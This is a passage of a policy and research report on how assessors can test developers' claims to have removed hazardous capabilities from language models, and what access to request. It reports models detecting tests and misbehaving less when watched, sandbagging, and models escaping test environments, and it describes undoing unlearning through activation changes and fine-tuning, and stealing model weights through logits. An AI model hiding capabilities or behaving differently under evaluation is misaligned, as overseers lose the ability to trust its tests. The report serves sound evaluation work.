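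Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used the logit lens to look for single facts that an editing method had supposedly deleted from an open model, GPT-J. They collected up to 20 candidate answers from the middle layers, reasoning that an attacker could often make 20 guesses, and found the right answer among them 38 per cent of the time. Rewording the question and sampling the ordinary output succeeded 29 per cent of the time with the same number of guesses, so most of the leakage in this case was visible without access to the internals. Extending the deletion to the middle layers as well reduced the logit lens success rate to 2.4 per cent, but the improved deletion was less effective against attacks it had not been designed for.

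A low reading can easily be mistaken for proof of removal. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) compared unlearning applied at different depths. Unlearning at layer 30 left the middle-layer readings almost unchanged. Unlearning at layers 9 and 16 reduced recall of the deleted facts to 1.50 per cent in English and 1.18 per cent in Hindi, which the paper treats as confirmation that the knowledge has gone from the model's internals.

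The results of Łucki and colleagues give reason to doubt that inference. Using Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, they compared two unlearning methods with ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous biology. The original model scored 64.4 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. The table gives the scores afterwards, first for ordinary answers, then for the logit lens at its best-scoring layer, and finally for ordinary answers while the researchers altered the model's activations. They always counted the most probable of the four options as the answer, so a refusal could not hide remaining knowledge.

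| Training applied | Ordinary answers | Best middle-layer reading | With activations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 45.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 48.2% | 50.7% |

RMU was the easiest of the three methods to reverse, even though the middle-layer readings suggested it had removed knowledge most thoroughly. Changing the activations brought back everything it had suppressed. Unlearning can rearrange activations so that the output matrix no longer decodes them, while the knowledge remains in the weights. A linear probe can also miss knowledge that remains, since the assessor may have chosen the wrong layer or token, collected too few examples, or looked for a linear pattern where the model uses a nonlinear one.

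### Changing activations to test cause and effect

A model's activations may predict the right answer without playing any part in producing it. An assessor can test whether they play a part by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

In steering, the assessor adds the same list of numbers, v, to the activations on every input:

new activations = old activations + α × v

A common way to compute v is to average the activations over one group of prompts, such as those the model answers fully, and subtract the average over another, such as those it answers evasively. The assessor tries several values of α, since too small a change has no effect and too large a one produces nonsense. If a single v makes the model answer hundreds of unrelated questions correctly, the answers must have come from the weights, because one fixed list of numbers could hardly have supplied them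 all. The same applies to the RMU result of Łucki and colleagues, who made the same changes for all 1,273 questions.

An assessor with gradients can go further, as Che and colleagues did, and compute the small change that most raises the score on some practice questions. This kind of search can also mislead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested models trained from scratch on text without hazardous biology. They searched for changes that made these models answer 32 practice questions correctly. The changes also raised scores on other multiple-choice questions, but they did not help when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers suspect that the changes drew out general tricks for multiple-choice exams. An assessor should therefore repeat the search on a model that was never taught the material and include some questions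 without answer options.

Activation patching copies activations from one model into another. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use three models: the original, the unlearned one, and one that was never taught the material. They run a question and its known answer through the unlearned model, copy its activations at one layer into the original model, and let the original finish the computation. If the copied activations still carry the knowledge, the original model remains about as confident of the right answer as before. If the knowledge has gone, its confidence drops. They repeat this with activations from the never-taught model to find out how large a drop complete removal would cause:

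share erased at a layer = drop with the unlearned model's activations ÷ drop with the never-taught model's activations

In one example, the answer was "historical fiction" and the model had been trained to reply that it didn't know. Patching the unlearned model's layer 13 activations into the original model lowered the log-probability of the answer by 0.299. Patching in the never-taught model's activations lowered it by 1.299, so the share erased was 23 per cent. The logit lens put the share at 100 per cent there. Averaged over all the layers that mattered, the share was 20.9 per cent with patching and 80.1 per cent with the logit lens. The original model's later layers could apparently extract information from the activations that the output matrix alone could not.

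Lee, Kim and Jo also tested how well various measures separate 30 models that had learned the material from 30 that had not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, patching scored 0.971 and the logit lens 0.927. A measure based only on output probabilities scored 0.947, higher than the logit lens, so examining a model's internals does not always work better than examining its outputs.

Patching can also show which parts of the material survived. A model trained to say "I don't know" scored 0.624 on the 21 yes-or-no questions, but less than 0.05 on every type among the other 340, including names and book titles. An assessor who tested only with yes-or-no questions would have greatly overestimated how much of the material had been removed.

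This test requires the assessor to read the unlearned model's activations and write to those of the model from before unlearning. A developer may be more willing to allow write access to an older model. Without a model that was never taught the removed material, unlearning attempts still rank almost the same, but their scores lose their fixed scale, so the assessor cannot tell how close any one model came to complete removal. The main comparison covered only versions of a Llama model with a billion weights, tested on short facts about invented authors. Nobody has shown that the method works for skills such as writing exploits.

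### Whether a poor score can be trusted

Activation access may also help an assessor judge whether a model was trying during a test. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues this. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published the post in May with AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing. They are concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

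The post cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model said it might be in a test at a rate of 0.8 per cent. Using probes and a tool that turns activations into text, Anthropic found unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent. Someone reading only the chain of thought would have missed most of it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

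Apollo had seen a similar effect in a joint project with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers deleted remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An assessor running that experiment would need to edit the reasoning text but would not need to see any activations.

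Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should get access to activations, fine-tuning and versions with reduced safeguards, plus any steering tools the developer uses in its own tests. Its argument concerns whether an assessor can trust a low score, and not directly whether a capability has been removed. A model might recognise a biology exam as a test and still do its best. But if an assessor suppresses the signs of evaluation awareness and the score stays low, deliberate underperformance becomes a less likely explanation. Apollo works with developers to evaluate models before release, so it would be among the first to receive the access it recommends.

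*Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2025, describes a blind test in which testers tried to spot sandbagging models. They had very little success using the models' outputs. They did somewhat better with probes, until false alarms undermined their confidence. Fine-tuning could restore the sandbagging models' full performance, but it also raised the scores of honest models.

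### What an assessor gains from the weights

Assessors who have the weights on their own machines can compute gradients for any input and use them to search for prompts or activation changes. They can also train with any loss function, without the limits and screening of a commercial endpoint. Only the cost of computing limits the number of runs. Hossain and colleagues' search over settings took 7,560 trials, which would be hard to arrange through somebody else's endpoint.

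If the developer also hands over the checkpoint from before removal, the assessor can compare the two sets of weights to see which layers the removal step changed. Łucki and colleagues looked for the weights that contributed most to suppressing the hazardous knowledge. For RMU, these made up 0.9 per cent of the model. Deleting them raised the biology score from 29.9 to 54.0 per cent, recovering about 70 per cent of what the model had lost. Deleting weights cannot add knowledge, so the recovered knowledge must have been in the other 99.1 per cent.

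Access to the weights also makes a result easier to repeat. A second team can run the same test on the same file years later with the same software and random numbers, while a commercial service may change or close in the meantime. The assessor can also be sure which model they tested by computing a hash of the file, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if even one number in the file did. For an open release, anyone can compare this hash with that of the public download. For a closed model, the hash doesn't prove that the developer's service is running the same weights, so the assessor would need to compare some of the service's answers or token probabilities with those from their own copy. A later section covers ways to run many of these checks while the weights stay with the developer.

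### Retraining models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch to test how models that were never taught a subject respond to long retraining. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two words associated with hazardous biology. The strictest version of the filter removed all flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training text. A milder version passed some of them to a second program, which kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

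Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard WMDP biology questions, far above chance, so assessors who use them may mistake such guessing for leftover knowledge. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added the test in which a model judges each answer separately.

Next, they tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers. They ran this test four times, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those methods, representation rerouting, but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology, as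 expected if they had none to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The runs took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run several thousand more. They think good training data would be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP data sets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Filtering also gives no protection if someone supplies the missing knowledge. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one.

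These models are small, and the researchers tested them only on factual questions. But the models are public, so other researchers can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered one and compare its resistance to retraining with that of a model of the same design that never saw the material. Almost no commercial developer could offer such a close comparison.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

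Before OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which was probably better than anything most attackers would have.

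The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, the researchers then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialist data sets, including one in which it had to find errors planted in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they gave it access to a computer terminal and trained it on 264 competition puzzles.

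On one test about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained model did better than human experts. An assessor with only text access to the public version would have learned very little about what its owner could do with it. The retrained model scored below experts on a harder task, finding errors in laboratory procedures. On all but one of the in-house biology tests, it did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. It led o3 by one point on the remaining test. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3.

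The extra training barely changed the model's hacking ability. The model solved none of the simulated networks without hints, and the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" level in either field.

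The study compared the model with o4-mini, which has similar general ability. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the model's training text and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material, but had not done that halving for o4-mini. After the same training to stop refusals, the two did about equally well on biology. The comparison is loose because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that only reducing the amount of training text on a subject may not weaken the capability much. O'Brien and colleagues got a clear effect by trying to exclude the hazardous material altogether.

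Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a determined attacker might do better. Their data sets were fairly small, they gave the model only simple tools, and they did not try further pre-training on the documents that had been filtered out. They also compared their retrained model with rival open models that they had not retrained, so the rivals may be stronger than they appeared. The testers worked for the company that wanted to release the model, though they had access and equipment that few outsiders could match.

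### What the weights cannot rule out

With full weights, an assessor can try every known method of restoring a capability, but a claim of removal also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. O'Brien and colleagues say their own attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case, and that other attacks might well recover more from the same models.

RMU shows how quickly such a verdict can change. Its developers tested it in early 2024 with full access to the model and reported that it withstood linear probes and an automated search for adversarial prompts. Within months, Łucki and colleagues had adapted that kind of search to RMU and raised the score from 29.9 to 53.9 per cent. They also recovered all the lost accuracy by changing activations. They attacked the weights that RMU's developers had published. Anyone who downloads a model can likewise keep the file and try again whenever a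 better method appears.

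## What to ask the developer for, and what rules entitle assessors to

The developer of a closed model controls what outsiders can do with it, so an assessor has to ask for everything the chosen checks require. The request should list the model versions, functions, budgets, documents, dates and publication terms, and state which check depends on each. The developer can then see which checks a refusal would affect, and may be able to offer an alternative that serves the same purpose.

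### Models, functions and budgets

If the developer claims to have removed a capability from a finished model, the assessor should ask for four models:

- the exact version that customers use or will use
- a reduced-safeguard version that has gone through the same removal step
- the version from just before the removal step
- a similar model that never saw the material

Without the exact version that customers use, an assessor may report on a model that nobody uses. The request should therefore require the developer to report later changes and leave time to repeat a few tests on the final version. Without the reduced-safeguard version, the assessor may mistake a refusal for missing knowledge. Without the version from before removal, they may think the removal step caused a weakness that the model always had. Without the comparison model, they may mistake new learning for recovered knowledge.

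The assessor should also ask to keep using the same versions after the developer replaces them. Charnock and colleagues point out that other researchers need this access to repeat the tests.

Precedents can help assessors negotiate over functions. Charnock and colleagues list cases in which companies let outsiders fine-tune a model on their own data, adjust some sampling settings or see log-probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their safety filters, with details of known weaknesses. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, so a request for activations or gradients will probably need a longer justification than a request for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning request should specify an endpoint without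 the usual screening, because that screening might reject the training data or block the retrained model.

Assessors can easily underestimate the budget they need. An assessor who fine-tunes three models for five different lengths of time, at four learning rates, on two datasets needs 120 runs. If each retrained model answers 500 questions, the tests need 60,000 queries. At two hours for each run and its test, the work would take ten days if done one run at a time, or one day if the developer allows ten runs at once. A tenth of this budget would cover only 12 runs, too few to support a finding that a model resists fine-tuning.

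The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supports asking for a generous testing budget. Developers of the most advanced models can sign its Safety and Security chapter to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to give evaluation teams enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineering support that includes help finding software bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

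### Information that changes the finding

Two assessors who run the same tests on the same model may draw different conclusions if only one knows what the developer did to it. Assessors should therefore request documents as part of their access.

The assessor needs to know how the developer carried out the removal: the method, the stage of training, the data, the layers it changed and any attacks the developer trained the model to resist. Otherwise the assessor may conclude that the weights have lost some knowledge when a separate program is blocking it, as in the system that Tiwary and colleagues built. The assessor may also rely on a check that the method defeats, such as a probe if the developer trained the model to resist probes.

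If the developer filtered the training text, the assessor should ask what the filter removed and how much got past it. Charnock and colleagues suggest several levels of detail, starting with a list of excluded subjects and sources. A developer could add estimates of how much dual-use material (text with both harmless and harmful applications) survived the filter and how common it is in each language. At the most open level, assessors could run controlled searches of the data. Without any of this information, an assessor who tests only in English may conclude that the model never learned a subject, even though the filter missed the same material in Russian. An assessor may also take correct answers about a neighbouring subject as evidence that the filter failed, when the developer deliberately kept that subject.

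The developer should also disclose which tests it used to train the model or to choose between versions. Suppose it makes 20 unlearned versions, each of which would answer 35 per cent of all possible questions correctly, and tries them on the same kind of 200-question, four-option exam. Chance typically moves each score by about 3.4 percentage points. If chance affects each score independently, the lowest of the 20 will be about 29 per cent on average, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The developer might choose that version in good faith and report its score. An assessor who reuses the exam would then overestimate how much the unlearning removed, because the model would still score about 35 per cent on new questions.

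Finally, the assessor should ask for every attempt the developer made to restore the capability, with the method, budget and result. A success on a small budget would be strong evidence that the capability was not removed. The details of failed attempts matter because "we could not restore it" may describe three quick trials or 300 careful ones. An assessor who doesn't know about the failed attempts may repeat them and take the result as new evidence of removal.

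Developers sometimes offer only an assurance. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. This is more useful than silence, but it doesn't show how hard OpenAI tried. A fuller disclosure would include the internal reports and transcripts, with hazardous details blacked out where they don't affect the result.

The Code gives evaluation teams a claim to some of this material. It lists the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results, each "as appropriate" for the risk and the method. It doesn't name the removal method or failed recovery attempts, although past results could reasonably include such attempts. However, signatories must describe all their safety measures, and the limits of those measures, in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.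 An assessor can ask the developer for a copy of that description.

### Time and the right to publish

The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, including time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. Outside evaluators have often had much less. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though elsewhere they say one week. They also report one week for Claude Sonnet 4. As of January 2026, they had found no developer that gave outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

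Four weeks is a reasonable length for assessing a removal claim. An assessor might spend three days checking that every function works and measuring baselines, then seven testing prompts and token probabilities while fine-tuning runs in the background. They might spend another five days following up unexpected results, and the last five repeating the main tests on the final version and checking the draft report with the developer. In a one-week assessment, one faulty batch of training runs could use up all the time for fine-tuning, and the assessor might then report a low score that better settings would have raised.

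The testing period should start when the assessor first has working access, and pause if the service fails. Staff who might reach unreleased weights may also need background checks, which the Code expects for contractors in that position. These checks should begin before the testing period. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot offer more time could partly compensate with better information or token probabilities, though extra documents help little if the assessor has no time to read them.

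The agreement also needs to include the right to publish. If a developer can suppress bad findings, readers will see mainly the good ones and think that removal works more often than it does. When outsiders test a model after its release, the Code lets a signatory delay or block publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The Code also forbids legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who follow certain rules, including not disrupting the service and not misusing personal data.

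The provisions on evaluations before release contain no such time limit. They require outside evaluators to protect commercially confidential information, and they mention evaluators keeping control over publishing their findings only for cases where a developer passes their reports to the AI Office. A contracted assessor should therefore copy the 30-day limit into the contract. Like the Code, the contract should also forbid the developer from storing, studying or training on the test questions without permission, because a model trained on them could pass the next assessment without having lost the capability.

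### What the EU's rules grant

The table sets out who gets access under the EU's rules and whether they name the functions that matter most for a removal claim.

| Provision | Who gets access | To what | Fine-tuning or internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Internal evaluation teams and qualified outside evaluators | "Adequate" access, including chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures | Names activations, gradients and logits, "as appropriate"; doesn't list fine-tuning as a form of access |
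| Code, Measure 3.5 | Outside evaluators whom the developer selects after release | Free access to the most capable released version, the matching version with the fewest safety measures, and their chains of thought | Names neither |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office and experts whom the Commission appoints | The model, through an API or other technical means, including source code | Names neither |
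| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | The same | Whatever suits the evaluation, possibly everything that employees can use | Names weights and the power to inspect and modify the system's state; doesn't name fine-tuning |

The Code's list of access functions omits fine-tuning, but two other provisions give assessors a good argument for requesting it. Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning as one method for drawing out a model's abilities and requires evaluators to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. Appendix 3.3 requires tests of safety measures under attack and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. If customers can fine-tune a model, an evaluation that doesn't include fine-tuning seems unlikely to meet these standards.

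The phrase "fewest safety mitigations" is ambiguous for removal claims. The Code counts data filtering and training a model to give unhelpful answers as safety measures, so unlearning might count too. A developer could then supply a version from before the unlearning and say it had met its commitment. That version is useful only as a baseline, so the request should also name the reduced-safeguard version and say which steps each version must have gone through.

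The duty to use outside evaluators also has exceptions. A developer can skip them if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, which depends partly on the new model scoring no higher on simple benchmarks. Unlearning could lower a strong model's biology scores to those of an older model, making the exemption appear justified. However, the developer must also know of no difference that could foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous, and knowledge that returns after a few steps of fine-tuning could well be such a difference.

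A contracted assessor can cite all this in negotiations, but the developer still initially decides what is "appropriate". The assessor has some leverage because signatories must tell the AI Office what access and resources they gave to internal and outside evaluators, or arrange for the outside evaluators to report this themselves. An assessor should ask to write that report, including any requests the developer refused, and should ask what access and resources the internal team received for the same tests.

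*Article 92* of the AI Act puts the European Commission in a much stronger position. The AI Office can evaluate a model to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, if the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate serious risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A request for access must state its purpose, its deadline and the possible fines for refusal. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and allow fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

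Under the *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to the machines that host the model, in addition to the items in the table. It can also set minimum speeds for the service and require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer can't see which tests the Commission is running. The regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning, but anyone with the weights and suitable computers can do it, and employee-level access would include fine-tuning wherever employees have that access.

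The Commission must appoint an assessor before they can use these powers, so a developer's invitation isn't enough. When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with that developer, or any other, over at least the previous 12 months. An organisation that relies on income from developer-funded assessments may therefore find it harder to be chosen.

So far, the publicly known uses of the new powers have been requests for information, which don't give anyone access to a model. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the first requests, in late August 2026, included questions about independent external evaluations. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asked what access developers offer to outside evaluators and what they do with the resulting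 recommendations. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the AI Office was still analysing the replies. By then the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that escaped their test environments, and Virkkunen said investigations could follow.

The Act's reach before a model's release is less clear. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models at that stage. But Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model enters the market, and that experts doubt it covers the escapes. A Commission official said it could apply if an escaped model affected the EU market. A removal assessment that stays inside the developer's systems would not affect that market,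 so for now an assessor who needs an unreleased model should rely on a contract.

### A sample request

Suppose a developer says it used unlearning to remove from a model, M, detailed knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous. Customers will be able to prompt and fine-tune M, but the developer will keep the weights. The assessor could prepare the fallbacks before sending the request below. If the developer resists most of the request, fine-tuning access is the item to defend longest, because customers will have it too.

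| Request | Fallback if the developer refuses |
|---|---|
| M exactly as customers will get it, with written notice of any change | The latest snapshot now, and two days with the released version to repeat the main tests |
| M after unlearning, without refusal training or filters, and with its raw chain of thought | The customer version with filters off, and its raw chain of thought |
| M from just before the unlearning | The developer runs the assessor's questions on that version and returns every answer |
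| A similar model that never saw the material | Fine-tune M on some of the removed facts and test it on unrelated ones, which the training can't have taught |
| Log-probabilities for answers that the assessor supplies | A query allowance large enough to sample each important question 3,000 times |
| 120 fine-tuning runs without screening, on the assessor's own data | The developer runs the jobs with the assessor's data and settings; failing that, the assessor applies the same unlearning method to an open model and retrains it |
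| Activations from chosen layers, before and after unlearning | The developer trains the assessor's probes and returns their predictions on test questions |
| A full description of the unlearning, including its data and any attacks it was designed to resist | The general type of method, and yes-or-no answers on whether the developer trained M against probes, fine-tuning or particular prompts |
| The subjects and languages that the training-data filter covered, and an estimate of what it missed | A list of excluded subjects and of the languages in which the developer checked the filter |
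| Every test the developer used to train M or choose between versions | A signed statement on whether it used the assessor's planned tests, and new questions written by the assessor |
| A record of all attempts to restore the knowledge | The cheapest successful attempt, and the number and largest budget of the failed ones |
| 20 business days from the first day of working access | Ten business days, with all documents two weeks in advance and further access after release |
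| The right to publish within 30 business days of sharing the findings, including a list of refused requests | The right to publish a summary that names the version, the checks and the refused requests |

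## Developers' security and commercial objections, and the replies

A developer who receives the sample request above has reasons to refuse almost every item in it. Criminals and rival companies would also want the models and documents it lists. The developer has to find staff to supervise the verification and may have to delay a launch.

Different objections apply to different kinds of access. The risk of weight theft is a good reason to refuse a copy of the weights, but a poor reason to refuse a query that returns the probability of one answer. An assessor should therefore ask which risk the developer has in mind for each kind of access.

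### Risks by kind of access

Hurel and colleagues mapped these risks for RUSI in May 2026. Google supported the project, which consulted 39 experts, including people from frontier developers, evaluation organisations and cybersecurity. The paper names seven categories of risk:

- Model theft: someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's outputs.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
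- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, which affects everyone who uses it afterwards.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets past the safeguards.
- Accidental exposure: someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise: someone steals an evaluator's login details.
- Access persistence: an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends, and someone exploits it.

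The paper also rates weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, which it treats as a possible outcome of the others. The table gives its ratings for three kinds of access. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly.

| Risk | Seeing outputs | Reading internals | Changing internals |
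|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | Not applicable | High |

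Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals carries the most risk, and a developer could cite them when refusing a fine-tuning request. But "changing internals" covers everything from using a fine-tuning endpoint to rewriting the weights directly. The high rating for manipulation makes most sense for a model that other people will go on to use. If the assessor retrains a separate copy and the developer deletes it afterwards, no customer uses the altered model. "Reading internals" also covers both a few layers' activations and the complete weights, but the high rating for theft refers to someone taking the weights.

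The ratings estimate how much each kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an assessor is to become one or to let one in. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Few of their real-world examples involve evaluators. Their examples include a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets, and WormGPT, a tool for criminals built from an openly available model. Meta's LLaMA is the only example of outsiders leaking a model they had received for research. These examples are weak evidence that assessors are dangerous, but the shortage of leaks is also weak evidence that they are safe, because hardly any outside assessor has had deep access to a closed model.

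### Theft of the weights

Model weights may be easier to steal from an assessor's office than from the developer's data centre, and whoever steals them can use the model without any of its safeguards. Checking a removal claim adds to the risk because the assessor wants the version from before the removal as a baseline. A thief who got that version would have the dangerous capability without needing to restore it, and the developer could never recall the file.

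Something similar happened in February 2023, when Meta gave LLaMA, including its weights, to approved outside researchers. The full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. Hurel and colleagues blame human errors, technical errors and inadequate protection. They cite a letter to Meta's chief executive in which US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticised the company for not restricting access to the model and its software.

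The leak is a strong argument against sending weights to assessors, because vetting the recipients does little to protect a file that any of them can copy. It is a much weaker argument against supervised access, in which the weights stay on machines that the developer controls and the assessor sends in questions, training data or probes. The assessor then has no copy of the weights to upload, and the developer can cut off access if something looks wrong.

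Supervised access still carries some risk, because activations can reveal weights. Many of a model's internal steps multiply a list of numbers by a table of weights. Someone who sees the numbers going in and coming out for enough different inputs can calculate the table, just as three shopping receipts for different mixtures of apples, bread and milk are usually enough to work out the three prices. A developer therefore has good reason to limit which activations an assessor sees and on how many inputs. The next section covers ways to do that.

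Charnock and colleagues also warn that gradients could help an assessor reverse-engineer a model, but some of the research they cite is about far simpler systems. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) describe an attack that used gradients to copy a network with only two layers almost exactly. They say such attacks do not scale to commercial language models, which are much larger and contain parts the attacks cannot handle.

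### Copying a model through its outputs

A rival without access to a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities by training another model on a large number of its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through automated queries. Raw chains of thought and token probabilities, which many customers can't get, would probably be better training data than ordinary answers.

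Carlini and colleagues showed that token probabilities can also reveal part of a model's design. A model's width is the length of the list of activations that it multiplies by the output matrix to get its logits. Companies often keep the width secret because it gives a rough idea of the model's size. Every set of logits comes from the same matrix, so once someone has collected enough sets, each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of sets needed to reach that point gives the width, and the collected logits give most of the information in the matrix.

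The commercial services returned log-probabilities for only a few tokens at a time, but they let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the rest. With OpenAI's permission, they found the width of five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed the figures. For two older models, ada and babbage, they recovered the whole output matrix for less than $20, apart from a mathematical transformation they could not undo. They estimated that doing the same to two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not try. OpenAI asked them not to publish the width of those two.

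OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive. One defence the researchers suggested was to stop customers from raising token scores and viewing log-probabilities in the same request. The attack was still possible without log-probabilities, but it cost about ten times as much.

The attack recovered a single layer. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack and no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer. Nobody could rebuild a dangerous capability from that layer alone. For comparison, the output matrix in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 holds about 2 per cent of the weights.

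An assessor would also ordinarily collect far fewer scores than the attack needs. Finding the width this way takes at least as many scores as the width squared, or about 67 million for a model with a width of 8,192. An assessor who checks 10,000 answers of ten tokens each gets 100,000 scores. Full logits are much riskier, because each query returns a score for every token in the vocabulary, and slightly more than 8,192 queries could be enough. A developer can therefore reasonably refuse to provide full logits but still score the answers that an assessor supplies.

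Distillation also needs far more varied material than most removal tests would produce. The fine-tuning plan in the previous section used 60,000 queries, but they repeated the same 500 questions about a single subject. The risk is greater if the assessor collects millions of raw chains of thought on many subjects. Hurel and colleagues recommend a contract that forbids assessors to log outputs for distillation, together with reviews of their query patterns. A determined spy could still keep some of the answers, but the developer could limit how many the spy got.

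### Stolen logins and access left open

An honest assessor can still lose a password or keep a working account for months after the project ends. Hurel and colleagues rate both risks as medium, even when the assessor can only send text to the model.

In April 2026, unauthorized users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Bloomberg first reported the breach. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group belonged to a private Discord channel and got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. They used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* adds that this person had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation on behalf of another company.

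The group also had to guess the model's online location. *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that they did this using the names Anthropic had given earlier models. They knew those names from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers. They reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. A source told Bloomberg that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, and Fortune (2026) reported that they still had access when the story came out. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

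This is the closest known case to what developers fear, and it shows that one misused login can undo a restricted release. The group reportedly used the model by sending it requests, and none of these reports says that they took its weights or saw its activations, so refusing assessors deeper access would not have kept the group out. The case supports giving each person a separate account, using addresses that outsiders can't guess, and making logins expire automatically. It also suggests that developers should hold their ordinary contractors to the same standard as their assessors.

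### Models without safeguards

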